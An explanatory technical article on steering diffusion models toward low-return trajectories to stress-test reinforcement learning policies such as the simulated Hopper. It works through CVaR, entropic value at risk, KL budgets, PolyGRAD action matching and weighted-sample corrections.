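# Using diffusion models to generate adversarial trajectories that stress-test reinforcement learning policies

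## What is an adversarial trajectory, and why use a diffusion model to find one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. An adversarial trajectory is a record of one run that a tester has searched for or generated because the policy earns little reward in it or fails outright. Diffusion models, which are generative models best known for producing images, can generate such records from scratch. Researchers use them to look for failures that ordinary testing would take a very long time to find.

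### A hopping robot and its worst runs

A simulated hopping robot makes the vocabulary concrete. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a widely used test environment, is a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that moves in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds the policy receives eleven numbers (the torso's height and angle, three joint angles and six velocities) and outputs an action, which consists of three torques for the joints. The state is the full physical situation. It includes one number the policy does not receive, the distance travelled. (An observation attack, which falsifies the policy's inputs and leaves the true state alone, is a different kind of test.)

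The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. Staying upright means keeping the torso above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. A run ends when the hopper breaks either condition, or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds). There is no separate penalty for falling, so a hopper that falls loses only the reward it would have collected in the remaining steps.

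The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run is a trajectory, written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H)$. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards:

$$Z(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), which steers a diffusion model toward bad runs, defines return this way and trains with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting has a large effect on which runs count as bad. A hopper that earns 3.5 a step and falls at step 430 loses 57% of its plain total but only about 1.3% of its discounted return, because $0.99^{430}$ is about 0.013. The hopper scores in the thousands that papers usually report are plain sums, as are the totals in the examples below.

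A policy can also earn a low return without failing. A hopper that stands still for eight seconds never falls and earns about 1,000, less than the roughly 1,500 earned by the hopper that fell at step 430. A search for low return therefore won't always find falls, so a tester who cares about falls has to check for them separately.

Now suppose two policies each make ten runs (the numbers are invented):

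| | Ten returns, lowest first | Mean | VaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300, 1,500, 3,500, 3,500, 3,500, 3,600, 3,600, 3,600, 3,700, 3,700 | 3,050 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Policy B | 2,900, 2,950, 3,000, 3,000, 3,050, 3,050, 3,100, 3,100, 3,150, 3,200 | 3,050 | 2,950 | 2,925 |

The means are identical. Policy A is faster on most runs and falls on two of them; policy B is slower and stays up. The last two columns pick up the difference. Value at risk, or VaR, is the return that marks off the worst share α of trajectories. If $F(z)$ is the share of trajectories with a return of at most $z$, then

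$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max\{z : F(z) \le \alpha\}$$

With ten runs and α = 0.2, the worst share is two runs, so VaR is the second-lowest return. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return inside that worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\right]$$

For policy A, that is the average of 300 and 1,500. When the worst share includes only part of a run, the usual convention is to count only that fraction of the run. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention. At α = 0.15, policy A's CVaR uses all of the 300 run and half of the 1,500 run, which gives 700. At α = 1, the worst share includes every run, so CVaR is the mean.

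The tail can also shift in trained policies while the mean stays about the same. *RAMAC* (2025) reports results for policies trained by reinforcement learning on fixed data sets, with a CVaR term in the objective. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing α between 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 shifted the CVaR noticeably but changed the mean score little. Part of that shift may come from averaging over a different share of runs, since the worst 5% can never average more than the worst 20%. On Walker2D, a simulated walker, the more tail-sensitive settings raised both the CVaR and the mean, probably because disastrous runs were common enough to lower the mean.

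CVaR can also miss failures. If they are much rarer than α, the worst fraction α of runs consists almost entirely of ordinary runs. Bourigault and colleagues prove that when the probability of anything less than a perfect return is below α, CVaR rises and falls with the mean. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested policies trained by reinforcement learning to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical policy fell about once in 110,000 runs. The worst 5% of those runs is 5,500 runs, about one of which is a fall, and no ordinary choice of α would make that fall noticeably affect CVaR.

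Random testing does no better at such rates. To be confident that a failure rate is below ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε runs. Training a typical humanoid policy took 300,000 runs, and a test that long could easily miss the falls of a policy only a few times safer. Uesato and colleagues got around this by training a network to predict failure from the starting posture, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same policy. They then ran the finished policy from the postures where the network predicted failure was most likely. This cut the median number of runs needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. The method depends on the clumsy versions failing in ways related to the finished one. It also searches only over starting postures and leaves everything after the start to chance. A generative model of whole trajectories offers a way to search over the rest of the run.

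### How a diffusion model generates a trajectory

A diffusion model needs its data as an array of numbers. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) arranges a trajectory with one column per time step, the state on top and the action underneath. For the hopper, each column holds 11 + 3 = 14 numbers, so a ten-step stretch is a block of 140 numbers and a full run is 14,000. The model treats that block much as an image model treats a grid of pixels.

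The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who developed it for images. It starts by ruining the data. Take a real trajectory $\tau_0$ and add a little random Gaussian noise, then a little more, over $N$ stages, where stage $i$ adds noise of variance $\beta_i$ and shrinks the existing signal slightly to compensate. A shortcut gives the result of the first $i$ stages in one go:

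$$\tau_i = \sqrt{k_i}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-k_i}\,\epsilon, \qquad k_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i}(1-\beta_j)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a block of standard Gaussian noise the same size as the trajectory, and $k_i$ measures how much of the original trajectory remains. (Papers usually write $k_i$ as $\bar\alpha_i$, but here α is the tail share.) Ho and colleagues used 1,000 stages, with $\beta_i$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last stage, the original is scaled to less than 1% of its initial amplitude, and the result is almost pure noise.

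Next comes training. The programmer draws a real trajectory, a random stage $i$ and a random noise block $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the mixture to a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ along with the stage number. The network has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its parameters θ to shrink the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\epsilon,\tau_0}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau_i, i)\rVert^2\right]$$

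Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean data. Suppose one entry of the block is a torso height of 1.25 (ignoring the rescaling that real systems apply), $k_i$ is 0.5 and the noise for that entry is −0.4. The mixture is 0.707 × 1.25 − 0.707 × 0.4, or about 0.60. If the network correctly predicts −0.4, the program can solve for the height and recover 1.25. The network has to work out the noise from context. If in the neighbouring columns the torso seems about to rise, a height far below theirs is probably mostly noise.

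Generation runs the stages backwards. The program begins with a block of pure noise $\tau_N$ and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner block from a Gaussian distribution:

$$p_\theta(\tau_{i-1} \mid \tau_i) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\tau_i, i),\, \Sigma_i\big), \qquad \mu_\theta(\tau_i, i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}\left(\tau_i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-k_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_i, i)\right)$$

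The mean $\mu_\theta$ is the current block with a small part of its predicted noise removed. The covariance $\Sigma_i$ is fixed in advance and adds a little new noise at every step but the last. After $N$ steps, the block is a new trajectory that resembles the training data without copying any single run. Guidance makes low-return trajectories likely by shifting $\mu_\theta$ slightly at each step.

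Older world models, which are learned models of what follows from an agent's actions, predict one step ahead and then use that prediction as the next input, so small errors compound. If each step enlarged an existing error by 5%, the error would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps. A model that generates all the time steps together doesn't feed finished predictions back into itself this way. In the design by Janner and colleagues, each denoising step uses information only from nearby time steps, but many denoising steps in succession make the whole trajectory consistent.

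The measured accuracy advantage of generating whole sequences is smaller than the argument suggests. In *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion*, Rigter, Yamada and Posner (2023) trained several world models on the same million recorded transitions and generated trajectories from each with one well-performing policy. They then replayed the same actions in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the hopper, and measured the error in the predicted states. When generating ten steps at a time, their whole-sequence model had the lowest errors on the walker, but on the hopper and HalfCheetah it came second to a diffusion model that predicts one step at a time. Its accuracy relative to the other models worsened at 50 and 200 steps, where compounding errors should affect those models most. Errors evidently compound slowly in an accurate one-step model. However, the one-step diffusion model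 has to run the full denoising procedure for every time step, which made it the slowest method in the comparison, so the practical advantage of whole-sequence generation is largely speed.

Even so, diffusion is slow compared with methods that don't use a world model. Foffano and colleagues needed three days and 20 hours on a cluster node with an A100 graphics processor to train each policy, while standard reinforcement learning without a world model took about half an hour on a laptop. Every synthetic trajectory takes dozens of denoising steps, and steering adds a gradient calculation to each step.

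Longer trajectories take more computation and accumulate more error, so researchers tend to generate short ones. Foffano and colleagues generate ten steps at a time, starting from a recorded state. For the hopper, ten steps last 0.08 seconds, while a full episode can last eight seconds. A body dropped from rest falls only about three centimetres in 0.08 seconds, so a segment that short can show a fall only if the hopper is already close to falling when it starts, or if the model gets the physics wrong. It cannot show how a normal hop turned into a stumble over a second or two.

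### From Diffuser to PolyGRAD

Janner and colleagues built Diffuser to find good behaviour. They trained it on recorded states and actions, trained a second network to predict the return of a noisy trajectory, and used that network's gradient to push each denoising step toward higher return. The robot carried out the first action of the finished plan, and Diffuser then planned again from the new state. On a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about level with the strongest earlier methods (77 to 79). Reversing the sign of the gradient steers the same procedure toward low-return trajectories instead.

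Two of Diffuser's properties matter for that purpose. The first is that it can join familiar pieces into sequences that never occurred in its data. After training only on straight paths through a plane, it produced V-shaped ones. This is useful to a tester because the failures worth finding are often missing from the records, but nothing guarantees that a new combination is physically possible. The second property is a drawback, because a stress test needs accurate prediction. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a predictor, inside a conventional planning algorithm, the result was no better than random behaviour. They concluded that its strength came from combining prediction and planning rather than from more accurate prediction.

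A more basic limitation of Diffuser as a testing tool is that its actions are those of whoever produced the training data. If the data came from a mixture of good and bad controllers, the hopper in a generated fall may make a move that the policy under test would never make, in which case we can't learn anything about the policy from it.

Rigter and colleagues addressed this with a method called PolyGRAD. Their aim was to train policies on synthetic data, and for that the actions had to come from the current policy. The difficulty is circular: the policy needs states before it can choose actions, and the model needs actions before it can predict states. PolyGRAD starts with random values for both and refines them together. At each stage the program

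1. predicts the noise in the states and rewards, given the current actions;
2. uses that prediction to estimate the clean states $\hat{s}$;
3. moves each action $a$ toward what the policy π would do in those states, by adding $\delta\,\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid \hat{s})$ and a little noise;
4. removes some of the noise from the states and rewards.

For a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient in step 3 is $(\mu(s) - a)/\sigma^2$. It pulls each action toward the mean, more strongly the further away the action is. The step size δ needs tuning because the actions bunch up at the mean if it is too large and stay scattered if it is too small. PolyGRAD adjusts δ after each batch until the actions have the right spread. Rigter and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of drawing fresh actions from the policy at every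 stage, but it worked very badly because each new set of actions changed the predicted states, and the actions then no longer matched what the policy would do in those states.

The actions PolyGRAD generated matched the policy closely as long as the policy was fairly random. In tests on the walker with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the actions followed the right distribution when the policy's standard deviation was 0.1 or more. Below that they drifted from it, and at 0.02 extra clusters of actions appeared three standard deviations from the mean. This is a problem for testing because engineers often switch off a policy's exploratory randomness before using it, which leaves the nearly deterministic kind of policy that PolyGRAD handles worst.

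Foffano and colleagues built on PolyGRAD. They kept its way of matching actions to the policy and added guidance that steers the states toward low return.

### Testing, training and estimating

People want adversarial trajectories for different reasons, and a method that serves one of them can be useless for another.

A tester with a frozen policy, meaning one that has stopped learning, wants to know whether and how it fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for any failure falsification, and distinguishes it from the search for the most likely failure, which also requires a model of how probable different events in the environment are. One real example is enough to show that a policy can fail, but the usual search methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and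 miss the others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Diffusion models have some appeal here because every sample starts from fresh noise, so a thousand samples can in principle show many different ways to fail. They can also generate failures that the policy would not really have, so each one has to be reproduced in a trusted simulator or on hardware.

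Someone training a policy needs many hard cases for it to learn from. Foffano and colleagues generate these by alternating between collecting real runs, updating the diffusion model, generating low-return segments and improving the policy on them. A single unrealistic trajectory does little damage in training, but a systematic error in the model would train the policy for physics that does not exist. Success is judged by the finished policy's performance under changed conditions, and the generated trajectories may never be examined one by one.

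A regulator or an insurer is more likely to ask how often the policy fails. Counting failures among steered samples overestimates this rate, because steering makes failures more common. The standard correction is importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues applied to starting conditions. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability density of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ is its density under the steered search, each failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose a steered search produces 200 falls in 1,000 runs, and every fall started from a condition that the search made 100 times more likely. The estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.2%, compared with 20% from the raw count.

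The correction needs both densities, which are hard to get from a diffusion model. In the form Ho and colleagues introduced, training optimises a bound on the probability of the data rather than the probability itself. A model can therefore be quite good at producing falls while the tester still has little idea how often they would happen.

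## How is a diffusion model steered toward low-return trajectories?

A diffusion model can be steered toward low-return trajectories by adding a small adjustment to each denoising step, in the direction that lowers the return predicted by a second neural network. Foffano and colleagues developed this method fully for policies trained by reinforcement learning, including a rule for the size of the adjustment. They intended the rule to keep the generated trajectories within the limits that define CVaR. It does limit how far the sampler can deviate, but less tightly than they set out to prove.

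### The adversary inside CVaR

The rule comes from a second way of calculating CVaR, in which an adversary changes the probability of each run but can't make any run more than 1/α times as likely as before. Policy A's two lowest returns out of ten were 300 and 1,500, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 was 900. Each run starts with probability 1/10, and the adversary can multiply that by at most 1/0.2 = 5. The worst it can do is raise the two lowest runs to 1/2 each and drop the other eight to zero, which again gives an average return of 900.

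In general, the adversary multiplies the nominal probability density of each trajectory by a density ratio $\xi(\tau)$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[\xi(\tau) Z(\tau)\right], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \left\{\xi : 0 \le \xi(\tau) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}[\xi(\tau)] = 1\right\}$$

This is the dual form of CVaR, and the set $\mathcal{U}$ of permitted ratios is called the risk envelope. The condition on the average keeps the total probability at one.

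The dual form connects CVaR with robustness. A slippery floor, for example, makes some trajectories more likely and others less likely. If no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the policy's average return on the slippery floor can't fall below its CVaR on the original floor. This bound covers only changes that reweight trajectories the original environment could already produce. The cap applies to the probability of the whole trajectory, so the adversary can leave most of a run alone and concentrate its changes on a single moment.

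The adversary's best choice is always to set ξ to 1/α on the fraction α of trajectories with the lowest returns and to 0 elsewhere. Sampling from the adversary's distribution therefore means sampling from the set $C_\alpha$ of trajectories whose return is at most VaR. A simple method is to generate trajectories without steering and keep that lowest-return fraction. This requires ten generated trajectories for each one kept at α = 0.1, which is often practical, but 10,000 at α = 0.0001, where steering becomes more attractive.

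### Replacing a cut-off with a slope

Steering a diffusion model toward a category of outputs normally requires a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a sample belongs to the category. Each denoising step then moves the sample slightly in the direction that raises the log of that probability. Membership of $C_\alpha$ gives no such direction, because a finished trajectory is either in the worst share or not. The probability is therefore 1 or 0, and its gradient is zero except at the boundary, whose location is also unknown at the start.

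Foffano and colleagues therefore replace the condition that a trajectory is in the worst share with $\exp(-c\,Z(\tau))$, where $c$ is a positive number. The logarithm of this expression is $-c\,Z(\tau)$, which slopes toward lower return everywhere. The replacement also changes the target, because a hard cut-off treats all trajectories below VaR alike and excludes the rest, while the exponential favours the very worst and still lets some ordinary ones through.

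The size of the push at each step follows from a short calculation. An unguided step draws the next block from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(\tau_i, i)$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. Near that mean, the return is roughly a straight line with gradient $g_i = \nabla_\tau Z(\mu_\theta(\tau_i, i))$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line gives another Gaussian of the same width with a different mean:

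$$\bar p_\theta(\tau_{i-1} \mid \tau_i) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\tau_i, i) - c_i \Sigma_i g_i,\ \Sigma_i\big)$$

The strength of the push is

$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \eta}{g_i^{\top} \Sigma_i g_i}}, \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{1/N}$$

where N is the number of denoising steps. The total allowance of 1/α is split into N equal factors η, one per step. (A second cap keeps the numbers in the block within a fixed range, but it stops mattering when N is large.)

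Dividing by the size of the gradient also means that the gradient sets only the direction of the push. If the return model's predictions all doubled, $g_i$ would double, $c_i$ would halve and the push would stay the same. The sampler therefore pushes just as hard when the predicted return barely changes with the trajectory as when it changes sharply.

### The sampler, step by step

The program starts with a block of pure noise and a state that it picks at random from recorded runs. Then, for each of the N denoising steps, it

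1. overwrites the first state in the block with the recorded one;
2. predicts the noise and computes the unguided mean $\mu_\theta$;
3. computes the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the states, and from it $c_i$;
4. draws the next, slightly cleaner states from the shifted Gaussian;
5. moves the actions toward what the policy would do in those states.

The network that predicts the return has the same design as the diffusion model (six layers of 1,024 units) but outputs a single number. It trains on partly noised trajectories because it receives these as input during sampling.

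Step 1 starts every generated segment from a state the agent has actually visited. The sampler picks these states before steering begins, so it doesn't search over starting points. The return gradient moves only the states, so it changes what happens to the agent while the policy still chooses the actions. Step 5 comes from PolyGRAD. Rigter and colleagues also clip each action to within three standard deviations of the policy's mean, which explains the stray clusters of actions that appear at exactly that distance when the policy is nearly deterministic.

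### How far the pushes can move the samples

The rule for $c_i$ also fixes a quantity that Foffano and colleagues do not calculate, the KL divergence between the guided and unguided samplers. For two Gaussians of the same width, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. For one denoising step that gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_i \Sigma_i g_i)^{\top} \Sigma_i^{-1} (c_i \Sigma_i g_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_i^2\, g_i^{\top} \Sigma_i g_i = \log \eta = \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

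The divergences of successive steps add up, so the whole path from noise to trajectory has a total divergence of log(1/α) nats. Different paths can lead to the same finished trajectory, and ignoring the path cannot increase the divergence. The distribution of guided trajectories therefore diverges from the unguided one by at most log(1/α) nats.

With α = 0.1 and N = 50, the total budget is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and each denoising step uses 0.046. This allows a push of length √(2 × 0.046), or 0.30 standard deviations of that step's noise. Ten time steps of the hopper contain 110 state numbers, so each push moves a typical number by only about 0.03 standard deviations. But the pushes can all point the same way, while the noise partly cancels. If the noise were equally large at every step, fifty pushes of 0.30 would add up to 15.2, compared with about 7.1 for fifty random draws of size 1, for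 a total shift of about 2.15 standard deviations.

Even if the return model is useless and its gradient pushes the samples in an irrelevant direction, it can't move them more than 2.30 nats from the diffusion model's own distribution.

### The proof that the ratio stays below 1/α

To stay inside the risk envelope, the sampler must not make any trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as it was before steering. Foffano and colleagues offer a proof that it doesn't, which requires each step's density ratio to stay below η so that the product over N steps stays below 1/α. This would be enough if each step's ratio did stay below η.

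Let u be the distance of the drawn block below the unguided mean, in standard deviations along the direction of the push. In the example with α = 0.1 and N = 50, the ratio of guided to unguided density is

$$\xi_i = \exp(0.303\,u - 0.046)$$

The proof requires the largest value of this ratio, but it uses the value at the guided mean, u = 0.303, which is exactly η = 1.047. The ratio keeps growing as u increases and reaches 1.75 at two standard deviations down. Half of all guided draws land beyond the guided mean, and for those draws the ratio exceeds the allowance η.

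Guidance can break the overall cap on finished trajectories as well as the limit at individual steps, as a simple case shows. Let the "trajectory" be a single number with a standard normal distribution, and let the return increase linearly with it. Suppose the denoising network is perfect and uses the cosine noise schedule that Foffano and colleagues chose. With α = 0.1 and N = 50, guidance shifts the finished samples down by 2.05 standard deviations. A value three standard deviations below the original mean becomes about 57 times as likely as without guidance, although the cap is 10, and about 46% of the finished samples exceed the cap. The proof assumes that trajectories stay within a bounded range, but a bound at three standard deviations would still allow the ratio of 57.

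The sampler can still generate useful training data, but it samples from a more extreme distribution than CVaR describes, and α is no longer the fraction of lowest-return trajectories it samples from.

### What the budget does correspond to

A limit on KL divergence belongs to a different risk measure, entropic value at risk. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) defines it for costs. For returns, it is the lowest average that an adversary can reach with a KL budget of log(1/α):

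$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) \le \log(1/\alpha)} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z] = \sup_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big] + \log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \right\}$$

The second form replaces a search over distributions Q with a search over one number λ. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses the same formula to find the worst average over uncertain transitions.

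Any adversary that obeys CVaR's cap also stays within this KL budget, because if no ratio exceeds 1/α, the average logarithm of the ratio can't exceed log(1/α). Entropic value at risk is therefore never higher than CVaR. The KL budget also allows some adversaries that the cap rules out. For policy A at α = 0.2, an adversary with a budget of log 5 can put about 81% of the probability on the run that scored 300, whereas the cap allowed only 50%. This lowers the worst average from 900 to about 630.

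If the return has a Gaussian distribution, the formula reduces to a simple expression. The worst average lies √(2 log(1/α)) standard deviations below the mean. At α = 0.1 the two measures compare as follows:

| | CVaR | Entropic value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the adversary | No trajectory more than 10 times as likely | KL divergence of at most 2.30 nats |
| Worst permitted distribution | The lowest tenth, with a sharp cut-off | The original bell curve, moved down |
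| Average return, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Share of trajectories more than 3 standard deviations down | 1.3% | 20% |

The adversary's best distribution under a KL budget has density proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(-\lambda Z(\tau))$, the same exponential form that Foffano and colleagues used to approximate the worst share of trajectories. The shape of their guide and the size of its budget both fit entropic value at risk better than CVaR. The fit isn't exact, because 2.15 is the furthest the budget could move the average, and a real sampler will usually fall short. The single-number example reached 2.05.

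*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) derives the same measure in a different way. Its agent optimises CVaR while allowing for errors in its transition probabilities, up to a fixed KL divergence. The problem then becomes optimising entropic value at risk with a smaller α. For example, with α = 0.1 and an allowance of 0.05 nats, the effective α is about 0.06.

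The KL budget's looser limit matters most to a tester when the diffusion model makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of the model's unguided segments are physically impossible and happen to have low predicted returns. Steering could raise their share to at most 10% under CVaR's cap, but to as much as 64% under a KL budget of 2.30 nats.

### What a ten-step return leaves out

The return that steers the sampler covers only the generated segment, which is ten steps long in the published version, so later rewards do not affect the steering.

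Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem with a small invented example. An agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the model generates three steps. The first action earns more reward within those steps, but the second leads to a reward of 10 just after they end. A guide that favours high return steers the model toward the first action, even though that action is worse by 7 when the later reward is included.

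A stress test with the sign reversed makes the opposite mistake. It generates the second segment, because that segment's three-step return is lower, and misses the action that actually lowers the policy's return by 7. The same can happen with the hopper. A hopper that pitches forward may gain speed and earn more reward than usual for a few steps before it falls, while one that lands safely and slows down earns less. Guidance toward low return over ten steps could easily favor the safe landing.

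To address the short horizon, Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues propose steering by advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state, counting all later rewards. They steer toward high advantage because they are training policies by reinforcement learning. On HalfCheetah, their two versions reached final scores of 4,865 and 4,642, compared with 4,188 for a return guide, though the return guide's standard error was about 490. On the walker the scores were nearly the same, and on the hopper the return guide did slightly better. These results are fairly weak evidence that the short horizon does much harm in training. It may do more harm in a stress test, because a segment that stops just before a fall leaves out the failure the tester is looking for.

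The guide could account for returns beyond ten steps by steering toward low advantage, or by adding an estimate of the final state's future return to the segment's own return. Both methods need a value estimate learned from the policy's experience, and that estimate will be least reliable in states the policy rarely visits.

Generating longer segments avoids the value estimate but makes the trajectories less accurate. Several short segments can also be joined, but each one uses its own KL budget. Five segments at α = 0.1 use 11.5 nats in total, as much as a single segment at α = 0.00001. To keep the total to that of one segment at α = 0.1, each of the five would need α = 0.63. A full hopper run takes 100 segments of ten steps, and each would need α = 0.977, which allows very little steering.

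### Cliffs and wrong slopes

The derivation treats the return as linear near the current mean. Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that this requires reasonably smooth rewards and state transitions, and that the guidance may be inaccurate otherwise. Robots that walk or hop regularly violate this assumption, because their feet make and break contact with the ground abruptly. The hopper's run also ends abruptly when its torso drops to 0.7 metres. The reward for staying upright is the same at 0.71 metres as at 1.25, so its exact gradient doesn't show that the torso is close to the limit.

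A learned return model smooths out such abrupt drops in return. This can help, because the model may predict lower returns for postures that often precede a fall, but the direction of the push then depends on how well it learned those postures. The model is trained on recorded runs, and a competent policy rarely falls, so the model has the least data on the kind of trajectories the sampler is steered toward. The fixed push size makes this worse. In the early denoising steps, the block is nearly all noise and the return model can hardly tell one block from another, but the sampler still scales the faint gradient up to a full-strength push.

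The return model also introduces a subtler error, which makes rare disasters harder to find. A network trained on squared error learns the average return of all the clean trajectories that a noisy block might become. Exact steering toward the exponential target instead needs the average of $e^{-\lambda Z}$, which a small chance of disaster can dominate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one noisy block will certainly lead to a return of 30, while another has a 99% chance of 33 and a 1% chance of 3. The average returns are 30 and 32.7, so the published guide would steer toward the first block and away from the one that could contain a fall. With λ = 0.2, the exponential averages are 0.0025 and 0.0068, so an exact sampler should weight the second block nearly three times as heavily as the first.

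### Correcting the bias with weighted samples

Guidance has this problem outside reinforcement learning too. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* that adjusting the denoising steps by the gradient of a target does not generally produce samples from that target. They keep the adjusted steps but weight each sample to correct for the mismatch.

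The program generates a batch of samples in parallel. After each denoising step, it updates each sample's weight according to how far the guided step departed from the target distribution. It then resamples the batch, copying samples with high weights and discarding those with low weights. With a large enough batch and an accurate model, the remaining samples follow the target distribution.

For the low-return sampler, the weight for one step could be

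$$w_i = \frac{p_\theta(\tau_{i-1} \mid \tau_i)}{\bar p_\theta(\tau_{i-1} \mid \tau_i)} \cdot \exp\big(\lambda_i Z(\tau_i) - \lambda_{i-1} Z(\tau_{i-1})\big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ rises gradually from 0 for pure noise to its final value λ for the finished trajectory. The fraction undoes the push, and the exponential applies the intended preference for low return. Both Gaussian densities are known, so the fraction is cheap to compute. If the return model is wrong about noisy blocks, later weights can make up for it, because the last weight depends on the predicted return of the clean trajectory. The correction can't restore a possibility that has already vanished from the batch, though. If none of the samples turns into the 1% disaster, there is nothing to copy.

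Skreta and colleagues tested the method on problems outside control, including a simulated cluster of 13 particles whose correct distribution was available for comparison. When they used a model trained at a high temperature to sample at a lower one, the correction cut the error in the distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048. With images, the weights varied so much that a whole batch ended up as nearly identical pictures. Shrinking the weights and resampling only during part of the process restored some variety, but a batch of 1,024 still contained only about 16 distinct images. Shrinking the weights also removes the guarantee of reaching the exact target. The same loss of variety could leave a tester with repeated copies of one failure when looking for many different ones.

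Some evidence for the correction comes from *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026), which applied it to robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations, on eight simulated manipulation tasks. The paper steered toward unusual actions rather than low returns, because its aim was to find new ways to succeed. The target range was actions rarer than 90% of the policy's normal output but not among the rarest 1.5%. The corrected sampler landed in that range 59% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary sampling, and never produced actions rarer than that range.

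Generating many samples and keeping the suitable ones did almost as well, at 55%, but overshot 8% of the time. Yu and colleagues also designed their guide to push samples back when they become too rare, so the correction alone doesn't explain the lack of overshooting. An adversarial sampler could similarly aim for a chosen level of return and stop there, instead of always pushing toward lower return.

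### Using the sampler on a frozen policy

Foffano and colleagues built the sampler to supply training data, and the policies they trained with it mostly performed better under altered physics than the alternatives did. A tester would have to change the sampler quite a lot to use it on a finished policy.

The main difficulty is lowering returns without relying on errors in the diffusion model's physics. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the hopper's starting state and actions determine its trajectory. The sampler fixes the starting state, matches the actions to the policy and steers only the states toward low returns. If the diffusion model were perfect, this steering could lower returns almost only through the randomness in the policy's actions. Any other low-return segment would have to come from an error in the model's physics. Such errors are useful up to a point in training, because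 the policy practises on slightly wrong physics and may learn to tolerate it, but in a test they produce failures that the simulator can't reproduce.

The tester should train the diffusion model on runs with varied conditions, such as different floor friction, extra weight or random shoves. The model then learns a range of outcomes, and steering can select the low-return ones. The tester also needs to record the conditions of each run, because states and actions alone don't show how slippery the floor was, and nobody could replay the segment without knowing that.

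The runs recorded during training include attempts by earlier, less capable versions of the policy. These are worth keeping when testing a frozen policy because they contain most of the falls, and the model can learn from them what a fall looks like. The generated actions must still be those of the frozen policy, which step 5 is meant to ensure. That step requires the gradient of the policy's action probabilities, so it works for a neural network whose internals are accessible but not for a rule-based controller or a product whose internals are inaccessible. In those cases, the tester would first have to train a network to imitate the controller, and any failure found might belong to the imitation.

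A nearly deterministic policy is hard to handle even with full access, because PolyGRAD's action matching is least reliable for such policies. One workaround is to add noise back to the policy for the search, then replay the results without it. The search can find failures that only the noisier version has.

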